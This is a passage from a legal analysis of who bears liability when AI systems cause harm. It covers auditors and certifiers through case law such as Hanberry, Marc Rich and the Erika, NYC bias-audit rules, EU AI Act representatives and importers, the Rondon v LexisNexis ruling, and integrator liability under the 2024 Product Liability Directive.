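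Hanberry could not claim under strict liability. The judges noted that the seal implied at most a test of samples, so an endorser should not be liable for a single pair of shoes with a manufacturing defect. This reasoning does not fit AI systems well, because every copy of a model is the same. If the copy the certifier tested has a defect, so do all the others, which makes having tested only a sample a weaker excuse than it was for shoes.

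Courts have not extended *Hanberry* far. The *Hanberry* court ruled on the pleadings, before anyone had proved that Hearst was careless. Eighteen years later, in *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), a California court called it the only reported decision in the state holding a publisher liable for a product it advertised, and refused to extend it to a magazine that had merely printed an advertisement. In a 2021 judgment about a poultry producer, quoted by the legal research company Alexi, a California court described it as a rule for buyers physically injured by a product.

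### Rating agencies and ship classifiers

Australian courts rejected Cardozo's argument when a credit rating agency used it, although the argument seems to suit rating agencies because anyone may read a rating. In 2006 Standard & Poor's gave its top rating, AAA, to a complicated debt product designed by the bank ABN AMRO. A group of local councils in New South Wales bought it and lost more than 90% of their money within about two years. The Federal Court found in 2012 that no reasonably competent agency could have given that rating, and an appeal court upheld the finding in 2014.

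An AI auditor could easily make a mistake like the agency's. Its calculation depended on how much certain credit prices usually fluctuate. The agency adopted ABN AMRO's figure of 15% instead of calculating one from the historical data, which gave about 28%. The agency had the access it needed, since anyone in the business could have done that calculation.

The Australian judges did not find the liability indeterminate. The agency knew the bank wanted the rating to show to investors in this one product, and the amount of notes on sale limited the total loss. The councils also could not have checked the rating themselves. EU legislators have since chosen a higher threshold. Langenbucher notes that a 2013 amendment makes rating agencies liable for intentional or grossly negligent misconduct.

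Ship classification societies inspect vessels and certify that they meet technical rules. Insurers and ports rely on the certificates, but English and American courts have rejected claims against the societies by cargo owners and shipowners. In *Marc Rich*, which the House of Lords decided in 1995, a surveyor for a Japanese society examined a cracked ship off Puerto Rico. He first called for permanent repairs, then accepted temporary welding, and the ship sank days later. The cargo owners lost about $6.2 million but recovered only $500,000 from the shipowner, because international rules cap what a carrier owes. The judges assumed that the surveyor had been careless but still rejected the cargo owners' claim against the society. They reasoned that the international rules already divided the risk between shipowner and cargo owner, that both insured on that basis, and that a claim against the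 society would upset that arrangement.

In *Sundance* (1993), a cruise ship hit a rock and sank after the American Bureau of Shipping had certified it. The owner sued the Bureau for $264 million, though the Bureau's fee had been only about $85,000. A federal appeals court in New York held that an owner is responsible for its own ship and cannot treat the certificate as a guarantee to the owner.

French courts reached the opposite result after the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled roughly 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil. A surveyor for the Italian society RINA had seen corrosion only weeks earlier but let the ship sail, with a closer inspection due in January. In 2012 the Cour de cassation upheld RINA's conviction and its joint liability with the owner, the manager and the oil company Total for about €200 million. The court found that RINA had been reckless, so RINA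 lost any protection it might have had under an international convention on oil pollution. The coastal towns among the claimants could recover even though they had never seen RINA's certificate, because French law requires that a fault caused the damage but does not require a statement addressed to the victim.

Certifiers in these cases were more likely to be liable if they made their statements to persuade the claimant's group. The bean weighers, Hearst and Standard & Poor's all made theirs for that purpose. Touche Ross reported to shareholders for another purpose, and the ship surveyors certified for owners, insurers and flag states. The type of loss does not explain the outcomes, since the cargo owners in *Marc Rich* lost physical property and recovered nothing from the society, while the Australian councils lost only money and won. The claimant's other means of protection also matter.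 Cargo owners buy insurance and shipowners control their ships, whereas a council could not redo the rating and a shoe buyer could not test the sole.

Evidence that a certifier had a warning sign helps to prove fault, as it did against RINA and against TÜV Rheinland in France, but it doesn't create a duty where the law recognises none. In *Marc Rich*, the surveyor had seen the crack in the ship, but the House of Lords held that the classification society owed the cargo owners no duty of care.

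On this reading, an employer that buys an AI tool because of an audit made for buyers has a fairly good claim against the auditor. The rejected applicant has a poor one because she never read the report and so did not rely on it. Under section 324A, the employer's reliance could substitute for hers, but that section covers only physical harm. In Munich she could try section 826 of the German Civil Code, which covers deliberate harm contrary to good morals. German courts have extended it to experts who certify something without any basis and accept that others may suffer. If the audit firm wrote "The tool does not discriminate" after comparing only men with women, she could make this argument, but it would be hard to win.

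### What financial auditors do when they cannot see enough

Financial auditors have standard terms for reporting missing evidence. As *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* explains, an auditor may qualify its opinion by noting exceptions or significant uncertainties, disclaim an opinion because it cannot form one, or give an adverse opinion that the accounts do not fairly present the company's position. Under international auditing standards, the choice depends on how much of the accounts the missing evidence could affect. If an auditor could not count the stock in one warehouse, it writes that the accounts are fair "except for" the possible effect of the missing count. If the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor must disclaim an opinion.

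Under the standards, an auditor who can see in advance that a client's limits on access would force a disclaimer should normally refuse the job. If the limits appear later, the auditor asks the client to lift them, raises the matter with those who oversee management, and resigns if necessary and lawful. Ernst & Young resigned in October 2024 as auditor of Super Micro, which makes servers for AI, writing that it could no longer rely on what management told it. The share price fell by about a third in a day. A committee set up by the board later reported no evidence of misconduct by management, so the resignation showed only that the auditor was unwilling to sign.

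These tools work mostly as threats. Shore reports that auditors rarely qualify an opinion except on technical points, because they and the client usually settle the problem first. A listed American company must disclose its auditor's resignation, but nobody has to disclose an AI auditor's, and the client can hire a replacement the next day. Under the AI Act, a notified body must tell other notified bodies when it refuses certification, but that rule doesn't cover private audit firms.

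Whether an auditor with only black-box access should qualify its report depends on which findings fuller access could have changed. A finding that a tool scores men and women alike on average needs no qualification, because queries alone can support it. But if the auditor cannot tell whether the outputs came from the system on sale, every number in the report is in doubt. A financial auditor in that position would disclaim an opinion, and an AI auditor should too.

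Auditors' own arithmetic helps with the cases between. They treat the risk of wrongly approving a set of accounts as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance of a serious error before anyone checks for it, and cautious auditors start by assuming it is 100%. Control risk is the chance that the client's own checks miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it. Audit risk is the product of the three. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. If it has examined the developer's internal testing and thinks that testing would miss a quarter of serious errors, its own tests may miss 20% of those, since 1 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. An auditor with black-box access has seen none of the internal testing, so it has to assume that testing catches nothing and reduce its own detection risk to 5%. To catch a fault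 that appears in 0.3% of cases, it then needs about 1,000 test cases instead of about 540. Extra queries can therefore make up for missing access, unless the fault lies in a kind of input that nobody thought to test.

Accountants also produce a more limited report, called an agreed-upon procedures report. The client and the accountant agree on a list of checks, and the accountant carries them out and reports the results without giving an overall opinion. Most black-box AI audits are closer to this than to an audit of accounts, and would be easier to defend if they were called agreed-upon procedures reports. For a test with paired CVs, such a report can fairly give the result, its date and margin of error, and state that the firm sent the CVs to an address the client supplied. It should name whoever chose the tests and list what the firm asked for and did not get. The results would not justify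 calling the tool "fair", "safe" or "compliant".

### The expectation gap

A careful report may still mislead people who know only that it exists. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks a certificate covers and what the auditor examined. Shore observes that people outside the profession often take an audit as a guarantee against fraud. Auditors start by presuming that management is honest and look for persuasive rather than conclusive evidence, because treating every document as a possible forgery would cost too much.

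The gap is probably wider for AI. Accountants and their clients agree on what words like "materiality" mean, whereas Langenbucher points out that researchers and lawyers still dispute the meaning of "fairness" and "explainability". She proposes that AI auditors publish their methods and standards in aggregate and attach a compact certificate or score to each audit. The published methods would help a court judge whether a particular audit was careless. I expect less from the scores, because people read too much into short scores.

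Auditors try to limit their liability with disclaimers, and courts have upheld some and rejected others. In *Hedley Byrne* (1963), the case that established negligent misstatement in England, a bank avoided liability because it had given a credit reference "without responsibility". In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender, knowing that the buyer would probably rely on the valuation, and missed an unsupported chimney that later fell through the ceiling. The House of Lords struck down his disclaimer as unreasonable. A person buying a first home usually cannot pay for a second survey, whereas a business that asks another business for a free reference can look after itself.

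How an auditor lets its client use its name may matter more than the small print in its report. If an audit firm writes a careful report but lets the vendor put an "independently audited" badge on its website, buyers will see the badge. *Hanberry* turned on a seal of that kind, and the refund wording printed on it did not protect Hearst from the injury claim. A firm that wants the protection of a narrow report should control how the client advertises it, because under the Massachusetts rule against wilful ignorance, failing to check would not help the firm.

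### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest test so far of compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if it has been audited for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the audit. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

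The central figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the women's ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 0.75. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not disability or age. It sets no minimum ratio, so an audit that finds a ratio of 0.4 still satisfies it. If the tool rejected everyone with a two-year gap in their CV, and gaps were equally common among men and women, the ratio would not change. Langenbucher notes that the metric catches some kinds of disparate impact and misses others. An applicant who reads "bias audit completed" will probably assume that the audit checked for much more.

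Few applicants get to read an audit. In 2024 researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society had students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer can therefore decide, after seeing an audit result it dislikes, that the law never required the audit.

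The city has done little to test those conclusions. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation and fall on the employer or employment agency, not the auditor.

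Private claims are unlikely to fill the gap. An auditor hired by a vendor knows that employers will use its report to comply with the city's audit requirement, so under section 552 employers could well be in the limited group to whom it owes a duty of care. But New York's courts apply the stricter test that grew out of *Ultramares*, one of the least generous in the country to people who rely on audits. Under that test, an employer would also need some direct dealing with the auditor.

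### When a report turns out to be worthless

Disputes over bad reports tend to stay between the auditor and the client. In 2025 the Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss their obligations. An academic noticed that the published review cited papers that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model, corrected the text and refunded part of the fee. The department said the findings and recommendations still stood. The refund went to the department as the client, and the people whose benefits the system can stop had no claim to one.

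Shapira and Eckstein's *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2023), a study of the outside firms that advise American companies on obeying the law, explains why even the client's side seldom sues. Shareholders who want to recover their losses must usually show that the adviser acted in bad faith, which they cannot do without internal documents. The managers who have those documents don't want a lawsuit that would expose their own conduct. The paper also argues that some managers hire outside experts partly for plausible deniability, which a thorough adviser would undermine. A vendor that commissions a bias audit mainly to have one is in much the same position.

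### Audits of frontier developers

Developers of the most capable models choose their outside evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators may see and publish. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish how much third parties were involved in their risk assessments, but does not require them to involve any. An evaluator's findings thus reach the public through a document the developer writes.

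Suppose an evaluator spends three weeks querying a model and reports no evidence that it could help with a serious cyberattack. The developer releases it, criminals use it to shut down a hospital's systems, and patients are hurt. Their claim would rest on section 324A, because the harm is physical. The section covers unpaid services, so working for free would not protect the evaluator. The patients would have to prove carelessness and causation, and probably also that the developer relied on the result. Reliance would be very hard to prove if the developer had set the release date before the evaluation began. The evaluator could also dispute causation by pointing to the criminals' acts.

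An evaluator faces little liability risk if the developer ignores its findings, but a great deal if the developer needs its approval before release. Giving evaluators a real say over releases therefore exposes them to more liability, which an evaluator funded by grants may not be able to insure against.

Investors would have a simpler case. If a developer sold shares to the public and printed a safety audit in the prospectus with the auditor's consent, the auditor would know the readers and the transaction, unlike Touche when it gave Stern 32 copies.

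## Representatives and importers: liability in place of an absent provider

An auditor pays, if at all, for something it did or wrote itself. Under substitute liability, the law can make a firm pay for what another firm did, because courts can reach the first firm but not the second. The claim depends on what the American company did, so it doesn't help the representative in Dublin to have kept perfect files or to know nothing about how the company trained its model.

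A victim who sues the same firm for careless checking has a harder task, because she must prove that the firm was careless and that its carelessness caused her harm. Suppose the Dublin firm carelessly failed to ask whether the American company had drawn up any technical documentation. If it had asked, the company would probably have produced the documents and sold the same hiring tool, including its penalty for CV gaps. Under substitute liability, the victim has to prove only what she would have to prove against the provider.

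Some EU laws impose substitute liability on representatives and others do not, and one firm can fall under several of these laws at once.

### What representatives and importers must check

A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative by written mandate before it makes a high-risk AI system available there. The European Commission's *Article 22* page lists duties beyond the file check and ten-year storage described earlier. On a reasoned request, the representative must give the authorities whatever they need to judge the system, including its automatic logs if the provider controls them, and help them reduce any risk. The representative must also register the system or, if the provider does that, make sure certain details in the entry are correct. The authorities may deal with the representative instead of the provider.

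The file check does not verify that the documents are true, so an invented test report passes as easily as a genuine one.

If the representative "considers or has reason to consider" that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately give its reasons to the market surveillance authority and, where there is one, the notified body. This warns the authorities, but they lose their contact in the EU. The Act doesn't say how hard a representative must look for such reasons, and *Schmitt* left the same question open for notified bodies. The representative may also see few signs of trouble. Representatives for medical devices must pass on complaints from patients and doctors to the manufacturer, but the AI Act has no equivalent duty.

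Providers of general-purpose AI models, which other firms can build into many different products, have had to appoint representatives since August 2025. Article 54 of the Act (Future of Life Institute online edition) requires these representatives to verify that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has fulfilled all its obligations under Article 53 and, where it applies, Article 55. The Article 53 obligations include a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 requires providers of the models with the greatest potential for harm to evaluate those models, reduce serious risks and protect the models against theft.

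A literal reading therefore requires a representative to verify that a developer has adequately reduced the risks of a frontier model. METR's researchers could not have done that after six days inside OpenAI. A representative has some leverage because the provider must enable it to perform the tasks in its mandate, which it could argue includes giving it access to test records. On a lighter reading, the representative only checks that a document exists for each obligation. A large developer can appoint its own European subsidiary, which may know more than an outside firm but is unlikely to end its parent's mandate.

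The fines cover only some of representatives' duties. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, points out that representatives can be fined as well as providers, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the provision he cites covers representatives' duties under Article 22, not Article 54, and the separate rule on fines for general-purpose models covers only providers. A provider of a free and open-source model whose parameters are public needs no representative unless the model poses systemic risks. A European firm that builds on such a model from China may therefore find that nobody in the EU represents the model's provider.

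An importer is a firm based in the EU that puts a system on the EU market under a non-EU company's name or trademark. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 23* page, the importer must verify that the provider has carried out the assessment procedure, drawn up the documentation and appointed a representative, and that the system comes with its CE mark, declaration and instructions. It must keep the declaration, the instructions and any certificate for ten years, put its own name and address on the system or its papers, and answer the authorities' requests. If it has sufficient reason to think the system breaks the rules or the documentation is false, it may not sell the system until the problem is fixed. If the system is dangerous, the importer must also warn the provider, the representative and the authorities.

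Under the article, the importer must "ensure" that the system complies, but it does so by making these checks, so the duty is weaker than the guarantee the word suggests. An importer and a representative who each confirm that the same file exists give a buyer little more assurance than one of them would. When an employer subscribes to an American tool directly over the internet, there is usually no importer, so the representative may be the only firm in the EU acting for the provider.

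The July 2026 amendments, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces them, left all three articles unchanged. But they allow the Commission to limit Articles 17 to 25, which include the duties of representatives and importers, for AI in products covered by a safety law that protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide where to do so.

### The case against LexisNexis

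The AI Act does not say whether a representative must answer for the provider's own breaches. The closest precedent comes from data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many companies outside the EU that handle the personal data of people there to appoint a representative. In 2020 Baldo Sansó Rondón, a businessman living in Italy, sued LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK in London as the representative of an American company, World Compliance. World Compliance owned a database that banks and other firms use to screen customers for money laundering, and the database included a profile of Rondón. He argued that LexisNexis was liable for every breach World Compliance was liable for. He wanted his data erased, notices sent to everyone who had received it, and compensation.

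The High Court struck out the claim in May 2021. The Law Gazette's *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK Ltd* (2021) reports that Mrs Justice Collins Rice began with a representative's daily work. It keeps a record of the foreign company's data processing, gives that record to the regulator on request and provides people with a local point of contact. It has no power over the data, so it could not erase a profile. She also reasoned that if the representative simply took the company's place, the regulation would not have needed to give it duties of its own.

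Rondón's best argument was a sentence in the regulation's preamble, quoted in Wiggin's *High Court rules that the EU representative of a foreign data controller*, which says that the representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company it represents does not comply. The judge answered that so large a liability needed clear words in the operative articles and could not be "blown in by the interpretative sidewind" of one sentence. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, had reached the same view. An early draft of its guidelines suggested that authorities could hold representatives liable, but the final version rules out liability "in place of" the company. It limits the representative's own liability to its duties to keep records and supply information, though authorities may send it fines and orders meant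 for the company.

Rondón had permission to appeal, but the case settled before the hearing, according to Global Data Review's *LexisNexis article 27 liability case settles*, so no higher court has reviewed the ruling. The law firm Bindmans explains in its *Case comment* (2021) that, under the ruling, claimants must sue the foreign company itself and ask the court's permission to serve the papers abroad.

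The reasoning applies with more force to the AI Act. Under the GDPR, individuals as well as authorities may address the representative, whereas Articles 22 and 54 of the AI Act mention only authorities. The AI Act also gives victims no right to damages from the provider, so they have no claim under it that they could bring against the representative instead.

The judge's point about lack of control is less persuasive as a general argument against substitute liability. It defeats Rondón's request for erasure, because a representative cannot erase data on somebody else's server, but it is much weaker against the claim for compensation, because a representative can pay money.

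### Five regimes compared

The rules on medical devices contain the clear words that Collins Rice did not find in the GDPR. The AI Act's file check closely follows the one in *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation. But Article 11(5) of that regulation also makes the representative of a manufacturer outside the EU jointly and severally liable for defective devices, on the same basis as the manufacturer, if the manufacturer has not met its general obligations. The AI Act has no counterpart. The contrast may not last, because the EU is revising the device rules and, according to the UK Government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*, is expected to adopt the changes in the second quarter of 2027.

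The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other internet services, takes a middle course. Under Article 13, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, the representative can be held liable for breaches of the Act, and the foreign company must give it enough powers and resources to cooperate with the authorities and comply with their decisions. Users seeking compensation under the Act, however, have a claim against the company.

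| Law | What the representative does | Does it answer for the absent firm? | Can a victim collect from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Keeps the processing record, passes on requests | No, only for its own duties | Not for the company's breaches, under *Rondon* |
| Medical Device Regulation | Checks that the file exists and the assessment took place, passes on complaints | Yes, if the manufacturer broke its general obligations | Yes, for defective devices |
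| Digital Services Act | Deals with authorities and receives their decisions | Yes, for breaches of the Act | Doubtful, since the right to compensation is against the company |
| AI Act | For high-risk systems, checks that the file exists and the assessment took place; for general-purpose models, that the provider has met its obligations | No, though it can be fined for breaching Article 22 | Not under the Act itself |
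| Product Liability Directive | Nothing: the directive adds liability to tasks set by other laws | Yes, for defective products | Yes, for injury, damage to property and loss of private data |

A representative appointed under one of these laws can still be liable under the others. The Dublin firm owes the applicant in Munich nothing for the American company's discrimination, but if it represented a maker of X-ray software, a patient could sue it under the directive for a tumour the software missed.

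### The directive's order of liable firms

The Product Liability Directive places liability first on the manufacturer, which includes the provider of an AI system. Makers of defective components can also be liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim may sue the importer and the representative too. According to the European Parliament's summary *Liability for defective products*, this is meant to ensure that consumers get compensation when a product comes from outside the EU.

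Some firms are liable only when others are missing. A fulfilment service provider, a company that stores, packs and ships goods it does not own, is liable only if there is neither an importer nor a representative, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*. If the victim cannot identify any liable firm in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. An online marketplace can be liable in the same way if it gives an average consumer the impression that it is the seller. If all of these firms are insolvent or gone, states may, but don't have to, pay victims from a public compensation scheme.

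For software, this order often leaves only two parties, because software isn't shipped from a warehouse and the foreign provider often sells it directly. The directive defines a representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to act for the manufacturer in specified tasks. The legal publisher Conventus Law reads this as a representative under product safety law, which seems sensible. Taken literally, though, the definition would also cover a firm that agreed only to be a software maker's contact for data protection. Such a firm would have no part in safety checks, and after *Rondon* it may believe it runs almost no risk.

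The directive's definition of "economic operator" (EUR-Lex) covers manufacturers of products and components, providers of related services, representatives, importers, fulfilment service providers and distributors, but not auditors or notified bodies. Those it covers make the product, help it to work, move it towards the buyer or formally act for its maker, whereas a certifier gives an opinion on it. Victims can still sue a certifier for fault under national law, as the women with PIP implants did.

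A notified body that has tested a system and read its training data is liable only if it was careless, while a representative that has filed a declaration is liable regardless of fault. This seems backwards, but it makes sense if the two firms serve different purposes. Legislators want a considered judgement from the notified body, while they mostly want the representative to be a party that claimants can reach. Strict liability would also make a notified body the insurer of every product it approved, including those with defects that no examination could find.

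The new directive makes representatives and importers liable in place of non-EU makers, but this does not help victims of a bankrupt European maker. PIP was a French company, so it had no representative and, within the EU, no importer. If its fraud had happened under the directive, no representative or importer would have been liable in its place when it went bankrupt.

### Arguments for and against

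The main argument for substitute liability is that injured people get compensated. A patient in Munich should not have to sue in California, and enforce the judgment there, because a European hospital bought American software. The representative is better placed to pursue the provider there, because it has a contract with the provider, knows whom it is dealing with, and, unlike the patient, can insist in advance on an indemnity or a deposit.

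Liability also gives representatives a reason to choose their clients carefully. RegDesk, a company that helps device makers with regulation, notes that Article 11(5) gives representatives a particular interest in checking that manufacturers comply, because they are liable even when the failure was entirely the manufacturer's. A provider that no representative will accept cannot lawfully sell a high-risk system in the EU.

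Making a representative liable regardless of what it knows also removes a reason to avoid checking. In the PIP litigation, a certifier that read PIP's purchase records became liable for ignoring them, so it would have been safer not to open them. A representative that is liable either way may as well read the records and drop the client if something looks wrong.

Critics can answer that these benefits depend on the representative having money. The AI Act sets no minimum capital for representatives, and the job needs little more than an office and a filing system. The EDPB notes that law firms, consultancies and private companies can all act as representatives under the GDPR, and that one representative may serve several clients. The Johner Institute's *Legal Requirements and Practical Implementation under MDR/IVDR* strongly recommends that representatives of device makers take out insurance,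 but this does not protect patients if a representative ignores the advice.

Representatives can also leave the business or raise their fees until small foreign providers give up on selling in the EU. Screening is meant to keep some providers out, but it is worse if a provider sells without a representative. Under the AI Act, authorities can then restrict or ban the system and fine the provider, but they have to collect the fine abroad. The Dutch data protection authority fined the Canadian website LocateFamily.com €525,000 in 2021 for having no representative in the EU. A representative may also quit when complaints begin, as the AI Act will often require. The directive does not say whether the representative then remains liable for products sold during its mandate. I think it should, since otherwise it could avoid liability by resigning after an accident.

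The most serious objection to making a representative liable is that it cannot make the product safer, because it does not choose the training data or take part in the engineering. It can, however, pass the cost of liability back to the provider, either by charging careless providers more or by seeking recourse after a claim. That works only if the provider has money and the representative can tell careful providers from careless ones, which it cannot do from a file check.

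### One firm, fifty providers

Suppose the firm in Dublin has three employees and represents fifty foreign AI providers for €6,000 a year each. Its income is €300,000 and it has €50,000 in the bank.

If all fifty providers sell hiring tools, the firm faces little liability. Product liability does not cover rejected applicants. The lower of the two ceilings on fines applies to a small firm, so the maximum is 3% of its turnover, or €9,000, about what it earns from one and a half clients. The firm could still read every file, but at 300 pages per provider and 30 pages an hour, that would take 500 hours, roughly three months' work for one person. Article 22 does not clearly oblige it to do so, and it could lose a client over each problem it found.

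Now suppose all fifty sell software that can injure people, such as tools for reading X-rays. Each has a 1% chance per year of a defect that leads to €2 million in claims. Half of the providers could pay, but the other half have little money, so claims against them fall on the representative. Its expected cost is 25 × 1% × €2 million, or €500,000 a year, well above its income. The chance of at least one such claim in a given year is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%.

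A careful firm would respond by screening providers, and it could check their solvency much more easily than the safety of their systems. It cannot test fifty medical systems on its budget, but it can ask for accounts, proof of insurance and a guarantee from a parent company. It could then drop the 25 weak providers or charge each of them another €20,000 a year. Either step would help patients, because they would more often deal with a provider that can pay compensation, and such a provider has reason to fix defects. Screening would therefore modestly improve design, even if the representative does not understand the software.

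A less careful competitor can undercut the Dublin firm. A firm with no money in the bank can keep charging the weak providers €6,000, because a claim can cost it nothing beyond the business itself. Those providers will go to it, and the riskiest products will end up with the representative least able to pay damages. If twenty patients then claimed €100,000 each, even the Dublin firm's €50,000 would give them only €2,500 apiece. The competitor would pay them nothing, and its remaining clients would lose their representative on the same day.

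Requiring representatives to show they can pay, whether through capital, insurance or a guarantee from the provider, would prevent most of this. The Digital Services Act comes nearest. It requires a company to give its representative sufficient resources to deal with authorities and comply with their decisions, but not to compensate victims. Without a rule on ability to pay, substitute liability works well where the representative is a large provider's subsidiary or an established importer, but badly for small providers with no assets in Europe, whose victims need it most.

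## Integrators: liability for a product built on someone else's model

An integrator chooses a model, builds a product on it and sells that product under its own name. It may know no more about the model's inner workings than the firm in Dublin does, but the Dublin firm can say that it never touched the product. The law treats the integrator as the maker of the whole product, so a defect in the bought-in model counts as the integrator's own.

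This rule is much older than software. In 1916, fifteen years before he shielded accountants from lenders in *Ultramares*, Cardozo wrote the judgment in *MacPherson v. Buick*. Donald MacPherson had been thrown from his car when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, but the court held Buick liable because it had not made a reasonable inspection, which would have revealed the bad wood. A carmaker whose inspection could not have revealed the flaw would have won, though it would lose under strict liability.

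### One maker for the whole product

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product even if customers only reach it over the internet. A component is any item, tangible or not, that a manufacturer builds into a product or connects to it, including a digital service the product needs to perform one of its functions. A language model that a medical app calls over the internet is therefore a component of the app, even though no copy of it is stored on the clinic's computers.

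If a defective component makes the product defective, the victim can collect the whole sum from the maker of either the product or the component. The integrator cannot defend itself by arguing that the fault lay in the part it bought, because a manufacturer is expressly liable for components it integrated or allowed others to integrate. One reason, given in the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), is that a firm that puts its name on a product gives the impression of assuming responsibility for it. The rule also makes practical sense, because a patient cannot tell whether the model, the instructions wrapped around it or the screen layout caused a wrong answer, and should not have to find out before choosing whom to sue.

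The integrator also decides what the model is for. A vague answer about chest pain does little harm in a computer game but may kill someone in a medical app. The directive reflects this in a defence that only component makers have. A model maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect lies in the design of the finished product or in the integrator's instructions.

Integrators can use the general defence for undiscoverable defects, but it depends on what anyone could have known, so their lack of access to the model does not help them establish the defence. If the model maker's engineers could have found the flaw, an integrator with only black-box access is also liable for it. A notice that AI makes mistakes does not protect the integrator either, because warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

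### Control after the sale

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. That defence fails for defects in software, software updates and connected services that remain within the manufacturer's control. It also fails if the product is defective because it lacks an update needed for safety.

Under the directive, a manufacturer also has "control" over a component or update supplied by another firm if it authorises or consents to the supply. One example in the preamble is a television sold as including a video app that the buyer downloads from another company's website. If a later defect in the app causes damage, the makers of the television and the app are both liable. Merely making a connection technically possible, or recommending a brand, does not amount to consent.

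An integrator that accepts terms letting the supplier replace a hosted model has probably consented to the replacement. The integrator is then liable for an update it did not request, could not examine and may not have noticed.

A large enough update can also change which law applies. If an update or an AI system's continued learning substantially modifies a product, then under the preamble the modified product counts as entering the market that day, and the ten-year limit on claims restarts. An update in 2027 could move a medical app launched in 2025 from the old rules to the new ones.

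### Evidence the integrator does not hold

Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, the court must, on request, order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may also have to compile new documents for this purpose. The court can restrict who sees trade secrets and can require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

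An integrator has its own test results, instructions and logs, but the model maker keeps the training records and update history. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a patient who sues only the integrator may get incomplete records. It is unclear whether records the integrator could demand under its contract count as "at its disposal". If they do, an integrator that fails to enforce its contract risks the presumption. The patient would do better to also sue the model maker, as manufacturer of a defective component, so that the court can order both to disclose.

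The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as a legal requirement to keep logs, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It presumes the causal link if the defect is established and typically causes such damage. When technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. She can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works.

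Defendants may rebut all these presumptions, but an integrator that wants to show the model was sound needs facts that only the model maker has. Not knowing those facts therefore works against an integrator, though it can protect a careful auditor, who is liable only for fault.

Under another passage in the preamble, a court may find a product defective without examining it if another product in the same production series has already been proven defective. The passage concerns products that people expect to be especially safe, such as life-sustaining medical devices. Since every copy of a model version is identical, claimants could argue that proof of a defect in one copy applies to all of them. It is less clear whether different apps built on the same version form a series.

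### What the earlier provider must supply

The AI Act gives some integrators a right to information. A firm that builds a new AI system on a model and markets it under its own name is the system's provider from the start. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026, deals mainly with firms that take over a finished system. Such a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose, for example by selling a general chatbot as a tool for ranking job applicants.

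If the German software firm in the Munich example sells the American tool under its own brand, it becomes the provider and must carry out the conformity assessment, unless a contract allocates the obligations otherwise. The American company is no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate. Since July, it has had to, where relevant, hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

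An initial provider avoids these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The American company can hardly use this exception for a hiring tool, which was high-risk from the start, but the maker of a general chatbot can use it by adding a sentence to its terms of use. The exception is fair to a company that never wanted its chatbot to rank job applicants, but an integrator that ignores the sentence has all of a provider's duties and no right to the chatbot maker's help.

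Another paragraph of Article 25 covers firms that build a high-risk system from bought-in parts. The provider and its supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The July amendments added AI models to the list of what a supplier may provide. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported during the negotiations that parliamentary officials wanted cooperation duties to reach the makers of general-purpose models. The paragraph lets the parties decide what help is necessary, so a model maker with many customers can offer its standard package and wait for the provider to accept it.

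### Article 53 and Annex XII

Makers of general-purpose models have owed information to integrators since August 2025, whether or not the finished system is high-risk. Under Article 53 they must keep documentation up to date and make it available to firms that intend to build on the model. Subject to trade secret protection, the documentation must give those firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and contain at least the items in Annex XII.

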